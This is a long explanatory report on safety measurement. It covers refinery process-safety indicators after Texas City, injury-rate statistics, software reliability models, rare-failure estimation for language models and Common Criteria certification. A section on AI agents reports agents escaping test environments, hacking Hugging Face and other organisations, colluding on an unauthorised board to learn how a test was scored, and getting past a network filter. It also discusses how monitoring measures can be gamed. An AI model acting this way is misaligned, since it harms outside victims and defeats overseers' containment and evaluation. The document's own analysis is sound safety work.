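Hopkins, a sociologist, thinks that the Baker panel confused whether an indicator is leading or lagging with which hazards it covers. The panel wrote that BP had relied too heavily on lagging indicators. But a leading indicator of injuries would have been just as uninformative about explosions as the injury rate, because both concern the wrong hazards. The panel's main proposal was itself a lagging measure, which combined fires, explosions, losses of containment and process-related injuries. The panel also defined lagging indicators as measures of harm in one place but included failed alarms, which may harm nobody, in another.

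Hopkins found the same problem in a guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive. For a plant's alarms, the guide suggests measuring the share of tests done on schedule, the share of alarms that fail a test and the number that fail in use. A failed test is a leading indicator under the guide's formal definition, but the guide also describes lagging indicators as measures of outcomes, which would make a failed test lagging.

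Hopkins considers the labels "leading" and "lagging" less important than whether an event happens often enough to give a meaningful rate. A national regulator can track deaths because a whole industry has enough of them. A single refinery may go years without one, so it needs to count something more frequent. Hopkins advises companies to start by counting failures of safety controls in use, and to use measures of testing and maintenance only if those failures are too rare to count.

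By this reasoning, Texas City's count of losses of containment was a usable indicator. If the losses occurred independently, a yearly count of 400 to 600 would typically vary by only 20 to 25 by chance. The increase of 208 was therefore far too large to be explained by chance, though more thorough reporting could account for part of it.

### The four tiers of RP 754

After Texas City, the CSB called for an industry standard on process safety indicators. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, issued one in April 2010 and published a third edition, API's *Recommended Practice 754* (2021). It leaves out slips, trips and falls, so a company cannot use a good record on those to make its processes look safe. The standard has four tiers:

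| Tier | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Losses of containment with greater consequences | An explosion kills a worker |
| 2 | Losses of containment with lesser consequences | A leak burns a worker, who needs medical treatment but no time off |
| 3 | Challenges to safety systems | An inspection finds that a vessel's wall is thinner than the acceptable limit |
| 4 | Operating discipline and management | The share of safety-critical equipment inspected on schedule |

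In its slides, API describes Tiers 1 and 2 as standardised, and it considers them suitable for comparing companies. Companies have more freedom to choose their own measures in Tiers 3 and 4. At Texas City, the repeated high levels in the tower would have belonged in Tier 3 and the unfinished repairs in Tier 4.

The standard assumes that trouble in the lower tiers tends to precede trouble in the higher ones. In a presentation for API, Keim describes Tier 4 measures as signs of weaknesses that may contribute to future Tier 1 or Tier 2 events. The assumption is plausible, but each company has to check whether it holds for its own indicators. *Process Safety Metrics*, a workshop by the Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), teaches companies to test Tier 3 and Tier 4 measures for their "leading value".

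One refinery has too few Tier 1 events to test convincingly whether they are related to Tier 3 events, so companies would need to pool their data. If 50 refineries each averaged one Tier 1 event every two years, and the half with more Tier 3 events had twice the rate of Tier 1 events, a year of data would contain about 25 Tier 1 events and have a little over a one in three chance of revealing the difference. Three years of data would have about a four in five chance. Even then, a refinery whose staff look hard for problems will record more Tier 3 events than one whose staff ignore them, which could hide a real connection.

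### How much an injury rate can show

American companies usually report injuries as a total recordable incident rate, or TRIR. An incident is recordable if the injury or illness needs more than first aid, causes loss of consciousness, or leads to time off, restricted work or a transfer. The formula is

TRIR = recordable incidents × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

One hundred full-time employees work about 200,000 hours a year, so a TRIR of 1.0 means roughly one recordable incident a year for every 100 full-time employees. A company with 5 recordable incidents in 1 million hours has a TRIR of 5 × 200,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 1.0.

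If a company has 5 incidents in a million hours worked, its reported rate is 1.0 per 200,000 hours, but its true long-run rate could be quite different. If incidents occur independently and at a steady rate, the count follows a Poisson distribution. A company that averages 11.7 incidents per million hours would have 5 or fewer only 2.5 percent of the time, and one that averages 1.6 would have 5 or more only 2.5 percent of the time. Converting these averages to rates per 200,000 hours gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.3 to 2.3. If the company has 10 incidents in its next million hours, its reported rate doubles, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 30 percent of the time if its underlying rate has not changed.

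Companies nevertheless use these rates to choose contractors and reward managers. Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues (2020), in *The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance*, calculated that a company would need about 300 million hours of work, or 150,000 full-time workers for a year, to establish a rate of 1.0 to within 0.05. They also analysed the records of ten construction companies, which they describe as 17 years of data covering more than 3 trillion hours. Between 96 and 98 percent of the variation in the rate was random, and a company's past rate predicted its future rate reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data. They found no discernible association between the rate and deaths.

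The reported size of the dataset is hard to believe. Hallowell and colleagues give the period as 17 years in one place and 15 in another. Over either period, their total of 3.26 trillion hours would take roughly 100 million full-time workers, far more than ten construction companies employ. If they meant billion, the workforce would be about 100,000, which is plausible. This correction would not affect the confidence intervals, which follow from the formula. It would weaken the result on deaths, since a smaller dataset contains fewer deaths and could more easily miss a modest association.

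Still, the result is evidence against a popular interpretation of the accident pyramid, which the safety writer H. W. Heinrich made famous. According to this interpretation, minor and fatal accidents share the same causes and occur in fixed proportions, so a company that prevents enough minor injuries will also prevent deaths. Hopkins points out that nobody in the airline industry would judge the safety of flights by how often an airline's staff are injured at work.

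### Under-reporting and rewards for low counts

An injury rate can fall because fewer people are hurt or because fewer injuries are recorded. If 20 workers are injured every year and the share who report it drops from 80 to 40 percent, the recorded count falls from 16 to 8 and the site appears twice as safe.

BP gave its staff a financial reason to want a low injury count. Half of the bonus for most workers at Texas City depended on cutting costs and 10 percent on safety, which BP measured by recordable injuries. Senior managers had individual contracts, which also left out process safety. The injury rate improved so much in 2004 that BP made an extra payment to the whole workforce.

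Staff also had a reason to keep quiet about near misses. The refinery's 2005 business plan listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a key risk. Flammable material had escaped through the same disposal system eight times before the explosion, and three of those incidents were missing from BP's databases. The Baker panel thought BP's systems probably led to under-reporting at its other American refineries too.

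Rewarding leading indicators can lead managers to favor quantity over quality. Hopkins warns that managers who are paid by the number of people trained can shorten the course to train more people. This requires no dishonesty, whereas understating equipment failures does. BP's experience shows that such rewards can have a strong effect. Until 2003, bonuses at its Texas City refinery depended partly on how many process safety fixes the refinery completed. The completion rate fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004, and the manager responsible for process safety linked the fall to the change in bonuses. The figures do not show how good the earlier fixes were.

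A company can depend less on its workers' reports by inspecting the protections directly. *Measuring & Monitoring Safety Performance With High-Energy Control Assessments* (Oguz Erkal and Hallowell, 2023) proposes that an observer list every hazard at a work site with more than 1,500 joules of energy, roughly that of a 10-kilogram tool falling 15 metres. The observer then counts how many have a direct control, meaning one that still works if a worker makes a mistake. Engineered barricades can qualify, but warning signs and training cannot. In the paper's example, a crew lifting a shelter over a pipe had direct controls for five of nine such hazards, a score of 56 percent. Observers can collect these scores much faster than injuries accumulate, though how well the scores predict deaths has yet to be shown.

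### What to count when AI agents cause incidents

AI developers began to have accident records of their own in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. In September it disclosed a fourth hacking incident, according to Reuters.

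These are lagging indicators of something close to process safety, since the agents got out of environments meant to contain them. The record is probably incomplete, because a break-in is counted only if the developer or the victim notices it. Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, and Anthropic's disclosure came about three months after the first of its incidents.

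It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The attack on Hugging Face could be one incident or 700, one for each agent. The Poisson calculation assumes that events are independent, but these agents communicated with one another, so counting each one separately would make the evidence look far more precise than it is. Counting the attack once is better for estimating how often such attacks start. The number of agents still matters as a measure of how far an attack can spread.

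Developers then need to divide the count by some measure of exposure. The number of requests is a poor measure because most requests come from people asking a chatbot questions, which gives it no opportunity to break into anything. Including them would be like counting the hours of BP's office staff around the world when calculating an explosion rate for its refineries. For the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, a more suitable measure is the number of hours agents spent on hacking tasks with some possible route to an outside network. For agents that handle customers' email or payments, it might be the number of actions that are hard to reverse.

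Suppose a developer has 4 incidents in 2 million agent hours, or 2 per million. The 95 percent interval is about 0.5 to 5 per million, so one more or one fewer incident next year would mean little. If the developer later has 8 incidents in 8 million hours, its rate has halved but it has harmed twice as many victims.

### What developers have to report

Current reporting duties resemble the top tiers of RP 754. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the law's categories involve death, injury or catastrophe, so it may not cover a break-in that hurts nobody. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours. The EU's Code of Practice asks for a first report within five days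 of a serious cybersecurity breach and within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure.

These rules do not require developers to publish agent hours alongside their incidents, so outsiders cannot calculate an incident rate. Developers mostly keep near misses private. A regulator that wants them reported has to avoid the mistake BP made with its workers, because a developer that expects a fine or bad publicity for every report has a reason not to look closely for near misses.

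### Early-warning indicators for AI agents

The share of agent activity that a developer monitors is a natural Tier 4 indicator, but a developer can raise it without improving safety. Suppose a monitor covers 80 percent of activity and catches 90 percent of the violations there, or 72 percent of all violations. If the developer replaces it with a cheaper monitor that covers all activity but catches only half of the violations, the indicator rises to 100 percent while the share of violations caught falls to 50 percent.

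Developers should therefore measure monitoring in the three ways used for alarms in the British guide. They can report how much activity they monitor, how many planted violations the monitor catches, and how many real violations it missed but someone later found. The last figure is the most informative if there are enough cases, but it is also the easiest to keep low, because developers can avoid looking for missed violations.

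Blocked attempts by agents to leave a test environment are near misses, like the Tier 3 events at a refinery. Their number may rise because agents have become more dangerous, because more agents are running or because the monitor has improved. Dividing the count by agent hours adjusts for the number of agents, and the share of planted violations that the monitor catches can be used to adjust for changes in the monitor. If the monitor caught 60 percent of planted violations last quarter and 90 percent this quarter, recorded near misses should rise by half even if the agents behave as before.

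Overdue fixes are worth tracking too, especially for flaws an agent has already used. A count of completed fixes would give staff the same reason to rush that bonuses gave managers at Texas City. An independent tester could discourage rushing by repeating the original attacks on a random sample of fixes the developer has marked complete.

The method for construction sites also applies to AI agents. A developer could list the ways in which an agent might do severe harm and calculate the share that have a control that still works if the model misbehaves. Running the agent on a computer with no physical connection to an outside network would count as a control, but an instruction to stay within the test environment would not, because the model could ignore it as a worker could ignore a warning sign.

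### Whether small failures warn of large ones

Frequent small harms can warn of a rare large one if the same safeguard protects against both. A chatbot's factual mistakes and rude replies don't meet this condition, and neither do slips and trips at a refinery. A developer could halve these chatbot failures without learning whether its agents can break out of a test environment. An agent getting past a network filter is more like a loss of containment, even if it does no harm outside. The Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent in training got past such a filter on 20 September 2026 and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The harm was slight, but the same filter might have been the only barrier to a more serious attack by another agent. OpenAI stopped the training run, whereas operators at the Texas City refinery kept starting up a tower after its liquid level had repeatedly gone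 off the scale.

Even a relevant incident count may be of little use in predicting the safety of the next AI model. The liquid in a refinery tower behaves the same way from one year to the next, but a more capable agent may set off fewer alarms and do more damage once it escapes. Small incidents could then become rarer even as the risk of a large one grows.

Developers have one advantage over refineries because they can run thousands of copies of an agent at once. If 1 run in 1,000 produces a near miss, 100,000 runs would produce about 100, enough to show within days whether a new safeguard has halved the rate for that model. To find out whether near misses also predict serious incidents, developers would have to pool their records, as refineries would, and agree on how to define a near miss and an hour of exposure.

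## Failure records and software reliability growth models

A refinery may go years without a serious accident, but a new program often fails several times a day in testing. Engineers record the time of each failure, then find and repair the fault that caused it. The program then usually runs longer before it fails again. Reliability growth models use these lengthening intervals to estimate how many faults remain and how often the program will fail in future.

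### Estimating how many faults remain

The Jelinski–Moranda model of 1972 assumes that a program starts with N faults, that each causes failures at the same rate φ, and that engineers repair each fault perfectly as soon as it causes a failure. After i repairs, the program's failure rate is

φ(N − i)

If a program fails twice an hour at first and once an hour after engineers repair 50 faults, those faults caused half of the failures. Assuming that every fault contributes equally to the failure rate, another 50 must be causing the rest. Real intervals between failures are irregular, so engineers choose the values of N (the initial number of faults) and φ (each fault's contribution to the failure rate) that make the whole record most probable.

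The Goel–Okumoto model of 1979 describes a similar process as a smooth curve. The expected number of failures by time t is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

where a is the number of faults that testing would eventually find and b is the rate at which it finds each one. Since each failure leads to a repair, a·e^(−bt) faults remain at time t, and the program fails at a rate of ab·e^(−bt). With a = 100 faults and b = 0.02 per hour, the model gives:

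| Hours of testing | Faults found | Faults remaining | Failures per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 2 |
| 50 | 63 | 37 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 86 | 14 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 98 | 2 | 0.04 |

After 200 hours, engineers have removed 98 percent of the faults, but the program still fails about once every 27 hours. The formula also implies that after about 1,070 hours, less than seven weeks of continuous testing, the failure rate would drop below 10⁻⁹ per hour, the limit for a catastrophic failure in an airliner. That figure is not credible, because it depends on assumptions that fail in practice.

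### Unequal faults, imperfect repairs and unrealistic tests

Faults differ greatly in how often they cause failures. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) describes a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, which found that about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure only once in roughly 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

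Suppose 5 of the 100 faults in the example each cause a failure only once in 10,000 hours. After 1,070 hours, testers will probably have found at most one of the five. The program will then fail about once every 2,200 hours, instead of once every billion hours as the model predicts.

Repairs can also add faults. If one in ten does, engineers need about 111 repairs to remove 100 faults, and a new fault may be worse than the one it replaced.

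The third assumption is that testing matches the program's operational profile, which describes the kinds of input it receives in use and how often each occurs. Suppose that a hospital program spends 99 percent of its time on appointments and 1 percent on drug doses, but testers divide their time equally between the two. If each part has a fault that causes a failure once in every 100 hours that part runs, both faults will appear about every 200 hours in testing. In use, the appointments fault will appear about every 101 hours and the dose fault only every 10,000 hours. The test record therefore understates how often the appointments fault will cause failures in use and greatly overstates it for the dose fault.

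The testers may have good reason to spend extra time on doses, where a mistake could kill someone. They can still estimate the failure rate in use if they weight each failure by how often that kind of task occurs in practice.

### How accurate the predictions are

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, fitted a simple growth model to data from an earlier experiment on six programs. The model assumes that each repair reduces the failure rate by a constant percentage. These are the results for one program, with the model's values calculated from the slope and intercept that Butler and Finelli report:

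| Faults repaired | Measured failures per input | Model's value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.0026 | 0.018 |
| 4 | 0.0021 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0.0012 | 0.0011 |
| 6 | 0.00077 | 0.00026 |

The model fits some of the measured failure rates poorly, although the correlation between the number of repairs and the logarithm of the failure rate is −0.91. The model's value is seven times the measured rate after the third repair and a third of it after the sixth. In the model, each repair removes about three-quarters of the remaining failures, but the sixth repair removed only 35 percent. An engineer who used the model to predict the next few failure rates would probably underestimate them.

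Even if the model were right, demonstrating very high reliability would be impractical. Assuming ten inputs a second, Butler and Finelli estimated how long engineers would have to test each program before the model predicted a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission. Finding the last necessary fault alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Growth models can still help a manager decide whether another month of testing is worthwhile, because engineers can check such short-range predictions within weeks. But a model that predicts well at one failure in 1,000 hours may not do so at one in a billion hours, and no experiment can check whether it does. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability one can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". The aviation software standard DO-178C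 gives no guidance on predicting reliability from measures such as the rate at which testers find defects. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's reason, which is that the available methods did not produce results that deserved confidence.

### The limit of failure-free testing

Engineers can avoid extrapolating from repairs by running the finished program and counting its failures. If it runs for t hours without failing, the 95 percent upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/t, by the rule of three also used in clinical trials. Showing that the rate is below 10⁻⁹ per hour therefore takes about 3 billion failure-free hours, which is 340,000 years on one machine or 34 years on 10,000. If engineers repair the program after a failure, they have a new program and must start counting again.

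Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely receive an input. If a system gets one input a day and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they would need only about 1.3 years of testing to expect one failure if the system failed at the rate they want to rule out. A flight-control computer receives ten or more inputs a second, so engineers can't speed up its tests this way.

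In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) similarly argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that requirements for the most critical software often lie near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve, and more often beyond what they can demonstrate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they explained that requirements of 10⁻⁹ per hour had prompted the 1993 paper.

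### What earlier evidence can add

Engineers usually know something about a program before they test it. They may have a good record with similar software, or a mathematical proof that part of the code meets its specification. They can use Bayesian statistics to combine this evidence with test results.

Someone who starts with no evidence, and so treats every failure rate λ as equally plausible, can make only a weak prediction after t hours without a failure. The chance that the program will survive another t hours is

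∫₀^∞ t·e^(−λt) × e^(−λt) dλ = 1/2

The first part, t·e^(−λt), describes how plausible each failure rate λ is after the test, and the second is the chance of surviving another t hours at that rate. A program that has run for a year without failing therefore has a 50% chance of failing in the next year.

If the earlier evidence is instead worth T hours of failure-free running, the upper bound falls to about 3/(T + t). Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁹ after 10,000 hours of testing would require earlier evidence worth 2,999,990,000 hours, so almost all of the confidence would come from what engineers believed before the test.

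People will also disagree about how much earlier evidence is worth. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by starting from a set of prior assumptions and reporting the whole range of answers. For example, a sceptic might give the earlier evidence no weight, while an optimist might count it as 90,000 hours without a failure. After 10,000 new hours without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 3 per 10,000 hours for the sceptic and 3 per 100,000 hours for the optimist. A regulator can then see how much the claim depends on the optimist's assumption.

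### Several versions of the same program

Aircraft designers reach 10⁻⁹ by combining parts that fail independently, and software engineers hoped to do the same. Separate teams write three programs from one specification, and the system follows the majority. If each program fails on one input in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail together with probability

3p² = 3 × (10⁻⁶)² = 3 × 10⁻¹²

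At one input a second, the system would have a probability of about 10⁻⁸ of failing in an hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence, the probability could be as high as about 1 percent.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that different versions of a program fail independently. They gave 27 versions the same million inputs. On average, a version failed on 0.07 percent of them. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on at most about 170 of the million inputs. The actual number was so much higher that Knight and Leveson could reject independence at the 99 percent confidence level.

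A likely reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Suppose that 1 percent of inputs are hard, and that each version fails independently on 7 percent of these and on no others. Each version then fails on 0.07 percent of all inputs. Both fail together on 0.01 × 0.07² = 0.0049 percent, which is 100 times as often as if their failures were independent across all inputs. The second version is still useful, since a single version fails about 14 times as often as both fail together. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini likewise find clear evidence of some gain in reliability but no agreement about how large it is.

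Testing can't show that very reliable versions of a program fail independently. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure.

### Counting dangerous failures separately

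A growth model normally counts every failure, from a misspelled name to a patient given ten times the right dose. If 4 of 200 recorded failures were dangerous, a model fitted to all 200 would mostly describe the other 196, and the overall failure rate could fall sharply while dangerous failures stayed as frequent as before. A model fitted only to the dangerous failures would track the ones that matter for safety, but four failures are far too few for a prediction.

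The international standard IEC 61508 treats dangerous failures separately in systems whose only job is to prevent harm, such as one that shuts down a chemical plant. Its measure is the probability of dangerous failure on demand, or PFD. In Zhao's simplified form,

PFD = Σ O(x) × P(x)

where P(x) is how often demand x occurs in the operational profile, as a share of all demands, and O(x) is 1 if the system fails dangerously on that demand and 0 if it doesn't.

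A shutdown program may handle high pressure or high temperature alone but fail when both occur at once. Its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.01 at a plant where 1 percent of emergencies involve both, and 0.1 at a plant where 10 percent do. If the program also shuts the plant down by mistake every month, the owner loses money but the PFD stays the same.

### Failure records for language models

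Growth models need faults that engineers can count and remove one at a time, which is not possible with a language model. Developers who retrain it to correct one bad answer may change thousands of others, for better or worse. Zhao cites a comparison showing that ChatGPT versions only months apart behaved very differently. A failure record covering both versions would be of little use for predicting the next version's failures. Recent researchers have mostly tried to estimate failure rates for one fixed model at a time.

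Even for a fixed model, the failure rate depends heavily on what the user asks. OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 90.9 percent of one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 percent of another, according to Zhao. Someone who took nine-tenths of their questions from the first set would get about 13 percent wrong answers, while someone with the opposite mix would get about 41 percent. Small changes in wording or layout also affect accuracy. In another study that Zhao cites, changing only the prompt format moved one older model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points.

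Language models usually have plenty of exposure, unlike aircraft. A chatbot that answers a billion requests a day takes three days to reach 3 billion, enough to support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per request. Recognising the failures is the difficult part. An automated judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000 would raise 300,000 false alarms over those three days, and people would have to search through them for the few real failures.

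The answers may not be independent either. If 2,000 answers come from 100 conversations of 20 answers each, and the correlation between mistakes in the same conversation is 0.5, they provide only about as much information as 190 independent answers. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that every task starts in a new session with no memory, but that assumption doesn't hold for most uses of AI agents.

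More modest claims about narrow services are feasible. Zhao's example is a customer-support model that handles billing disputes. Its owner accepts a version only if the 95 percent upper bound on the rate of serious failures is below 2.5 percent of conversations. About 120 representative conversations without a serious failure would be enough, if they are independent and the reviewers judge them correctly. The claim would no longer apply once the owner changed the model, its instructions or the documents it uses.

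### Estimating rare failures

A model that answers a harmful request safely once may still answer it harmfully on another try. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal et al., 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get past their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always gave its most likely wording, it answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully. When it was sampled 10,000 times per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the share rose from 1 to 27 percent.

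Taking 10,000 samples for every request is expensive, but language models allow a shortcut that most software doesn't. Testers with access to the model can calculate how likely it was to give any particular answer. Angell and colleagues altered each model's internal activity to make harmful answers common, sampled from the altered version and corrected for the change:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

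Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 if not, p(x) is the original model's probability of giving that answer, and q(x) is the altered model's. Suppose the altered model gives harmful answers 10 percent of the time, and each is 1,000 times as likely as under the original model. Among 500 samples, about 50 will be harmful, each with a weight p(x)/q(x) of 0.001. The estimate is 50 × 0.001 ÷ 500, or 1 in 10,000. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would probably include no harmful ones.

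This method, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It also showed that the chance of a harmful answer under one phrasing is a poor guide to the chance under another. Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated 1 in 8 million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, but the chance was 28 percent for the worst of 25 rewordings. The smaller figure is uncertain because Angell and colleagues checked their method against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, too few to confirm such a small probability.

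Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) checked much smaller probabilities in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They altered the weights of two small models and estimated the probabilities of more than 300 events, some as rare as 10⁻⁹, for which they had reliable reference values. For one family of events rarer than 10⁻⁷, their method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. With 128 samples per estimate on the smaller model, GPT-2, on average 95 percent of estimates came within a factor of about 16 of the true value. That is impressive for events this rare, but the researchers built the events so that they could verify the answers. A real failure, such as an agent deleting a company's database, would be much harder to define and search for.

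Importance sampling can underestimate the probability of harm without warning, because the altered model may never produce some kinds of harmful answer that the original can. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift computation to the unfinished answers that seem most likely to turn harmful. They report that this is more efficient and reliable than ordinary sampling, but it could also miss harmful answers that seem harmless at first.

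*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ in very small models. Some searches found no failures and returned an estimate of zero. Another method tended to overestimate, so it was the better choice when the researchers penalised underestimates heavily. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of more likely steps. If each of nine steps has a 1 in 10 chance once the previous one has happened, the whole event has a probability of 10⁻⁹, but testers need to estimate only the nine larger probabilities.

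### Forecasting from a small test to a large deployment

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart to a growth model, but it extrapolates over the number of requests instead of the number of repairs. It measures how likely each request in a small test is to produce a harmful answer, then uses the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest one in a much larger set. The method assumes that, in the tail, the negative logarithm of the highest probability shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold.

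Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 0.1 percent chance of producing a harmful answer and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 percent chance. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are −6.9 and −4.6, so the magnitude falls by a third. Reducing the magnitude by a third twice more gives −3.1 and then −2.0, which means a 13 percent chance for the worst request in 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues used a test of 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their tests of this kind, the method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that used the average request as well as the extremes. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release, but they were tested only for up to 1,000 times as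 many requests as the small test, and they assume that later requests will resemble the earlier ones.

A failure forecast based on ordinary use does not hold for attackers, who may, for example, repeat a promising request. If a request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who sends it 10,000 times has about a 63 percent chance of getting at least one. A developer can limit repeated requests from one account, but attackers can open more accounts. Developers therefore also need a separate test in which people try to cause the failure.

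Running more copies of the same model doesn't provide the protection that engineers wanted from separate versions. Suppose a company asks three copies the same question and follows the majority. If each copy has a 10 percent chance of a mistake on that question, the majority is wrong only about 3 percent of the time, but if each has a 90 percent chance, the majority is wrong 97 percent of the time. Using models from different developers may help, as separate programming teams did, but the company would have to measure how often they fail on the same questions.

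## Independent evaluation and assurance levels

A firewall can run for years without a failure and still let in the first skilled attacker who tries it. Buyers of security products therefore need evidence beyond a failure record, and few can collect it themselves. Many rely on the Common Criteria, an international standard under which independent laboratories evaluate products from smartcards to operating systems. A national authority reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate. More than thirty countries recognise these certificates, according to *SoK* (2026), a laboratory evaluator's review of how evaluations go wrong.

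The standard's functional requirements describe a product's protections, such as encrypting stored files or locking an account after several wrong passwords. Separate assurance requirements describe how those protections are checked, including whether the laboratory has to read the source code.

The target of evaluation is the product, or the part of it, that the laboratory examines. The maker describes it in a security target, a document that lists its protections, the threats it should resist and the conditions in which people will use it. Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) explain in *sec-certs* that makers usually start the security target from a protection profile, a template for one type of product, such as smartcards. The laboratory then checks whether the product matches its security target.

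### The seven levels

Assurance requirements come in seven standard packages, the Evaluation Assurance Levels (EAL). The current edition of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), defines them roughly as follows:

| Level | What the laboratory examines | Attackers the product should resist |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | The product as sold, its manuals and a basic description of its interfaces | Those using publicly known flaws |
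| EAL2 | Also a basic design and the maker's own test results | Basic |
| EAL3 | Also more complete tests and the security of the development site | Basic |
| EAL4 | Also a detailed design and the source code | Slightly above basic |
| EAL5 | Also a design in semi-formal notation, which has fixed rules | Moderate |
| EAL6 | Also a mathematical model of some security rules | High |
| EAL7 | Also a mathematical specification, and the laboratory confirms all the maker's tests | High |

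A laboratory can complete an EAL1 evaluation without the maker's help. EAL4 is probably the highest level that makers can afford to add to an existing product line. EAL7 is practical only for products with a narrow security function, because engineers have to analyse the design mathematically. EAL2 requires only an informal description of the design, according to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019).

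### A high level with few protections

Suppose that two companies sell encrypted USB drives:

| | Drive A | Drive B |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypts files | Yes | Yes |
| Locks after ten wrong passwords | No | Yes |
| Erases its key if someone opens the case | No | Yes |
| Rejects software updates from strangers | No | Yes |
| Assurance level | EAL5 | EAL1 |

Drive A's security target covers only file encryption, on the assumption that the owner chooses a long password. The laboratory examined the encryption closely and found it sound. But if the owner chooses a four-digit code, a thief who tries one code a second will get in within three hours. On Drive B, the same thief gets only ten guesses, which give a 0.1 percent chance of success if the lock works. The laboratory tested Drive B's lock but did not study its design or code, so it is more likely to have missed a flaw there.

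*Defining Security Requirements with the Common Criteria* (2022) explains that an assurance level measures how thoroughly a laboratory tested a product, not how secure the product is. A higher level indicates a more secure product only if the products being compared have the same protections and those protections suit how the products will be used.

### Flaws in certified products

Researchers have found critical flaws in products with high assurance levels. Janovsky and colleagues list three, called ROCA, Minerva and TPM-Fail, that let attackers recover private keys. In ROCA, which researchers announced in 2017, chips used a shortcut to generate the prime numbers behind their keys. The shortcut left a pattern that an attacker could use to work out a private key from the public one.

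Microsoft had an early-2000s version of Windows certified at EAL4 and still had to release many security patches for it. According to a critique that Janovsky and colleagues cite, the evaluation assumed a well-managed, non-hostile community of users. It therefore couldn't show how well Windows would resist criminals on the internet. Defenders of the standard can reply that the security target stated this assumption and that a certificate never guarantees a product is free of flaws. That is a fair defense of the laboratory, but a buyer who sees only "EAL4" in a brochure doesn't learn what the evaluation assumed.

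Critics also object that evaluators judge documents more than products. The standard concentrates on the development process, on the theory that a sound process will probably produce a secure product. Even at the highest levels, makers must mathematically verify the specification but not the finished code, so a programmer can still introduce a bug when implementing a proven design. However, laboratories test the product and try to break into it at every level, and from EAL4 upwards they also examine code.

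Certification usually takes months or years and costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, so a small company with a good product may be unable to afford it. The certificate also covers only one configuration. If the maker later repairs a flaw, the owner has to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version that no laboratory has examined.

National authorities can approve small changes without a full re-evaluation, and laboratories can reuse some of their work for related products. *Chain of trust* (2024) reports that the German and Dutch authorities also require the oldest certificate in a chain of certified components to be re-evaluated every 18 months. These partial remedies suit a smartcard better than a cloud service that changes every day. *SoK* names cloud services, continuous updates and AI components as products that strain the fixed-configuration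 model.

### Whether higher levels mean fewer vulnerabilities

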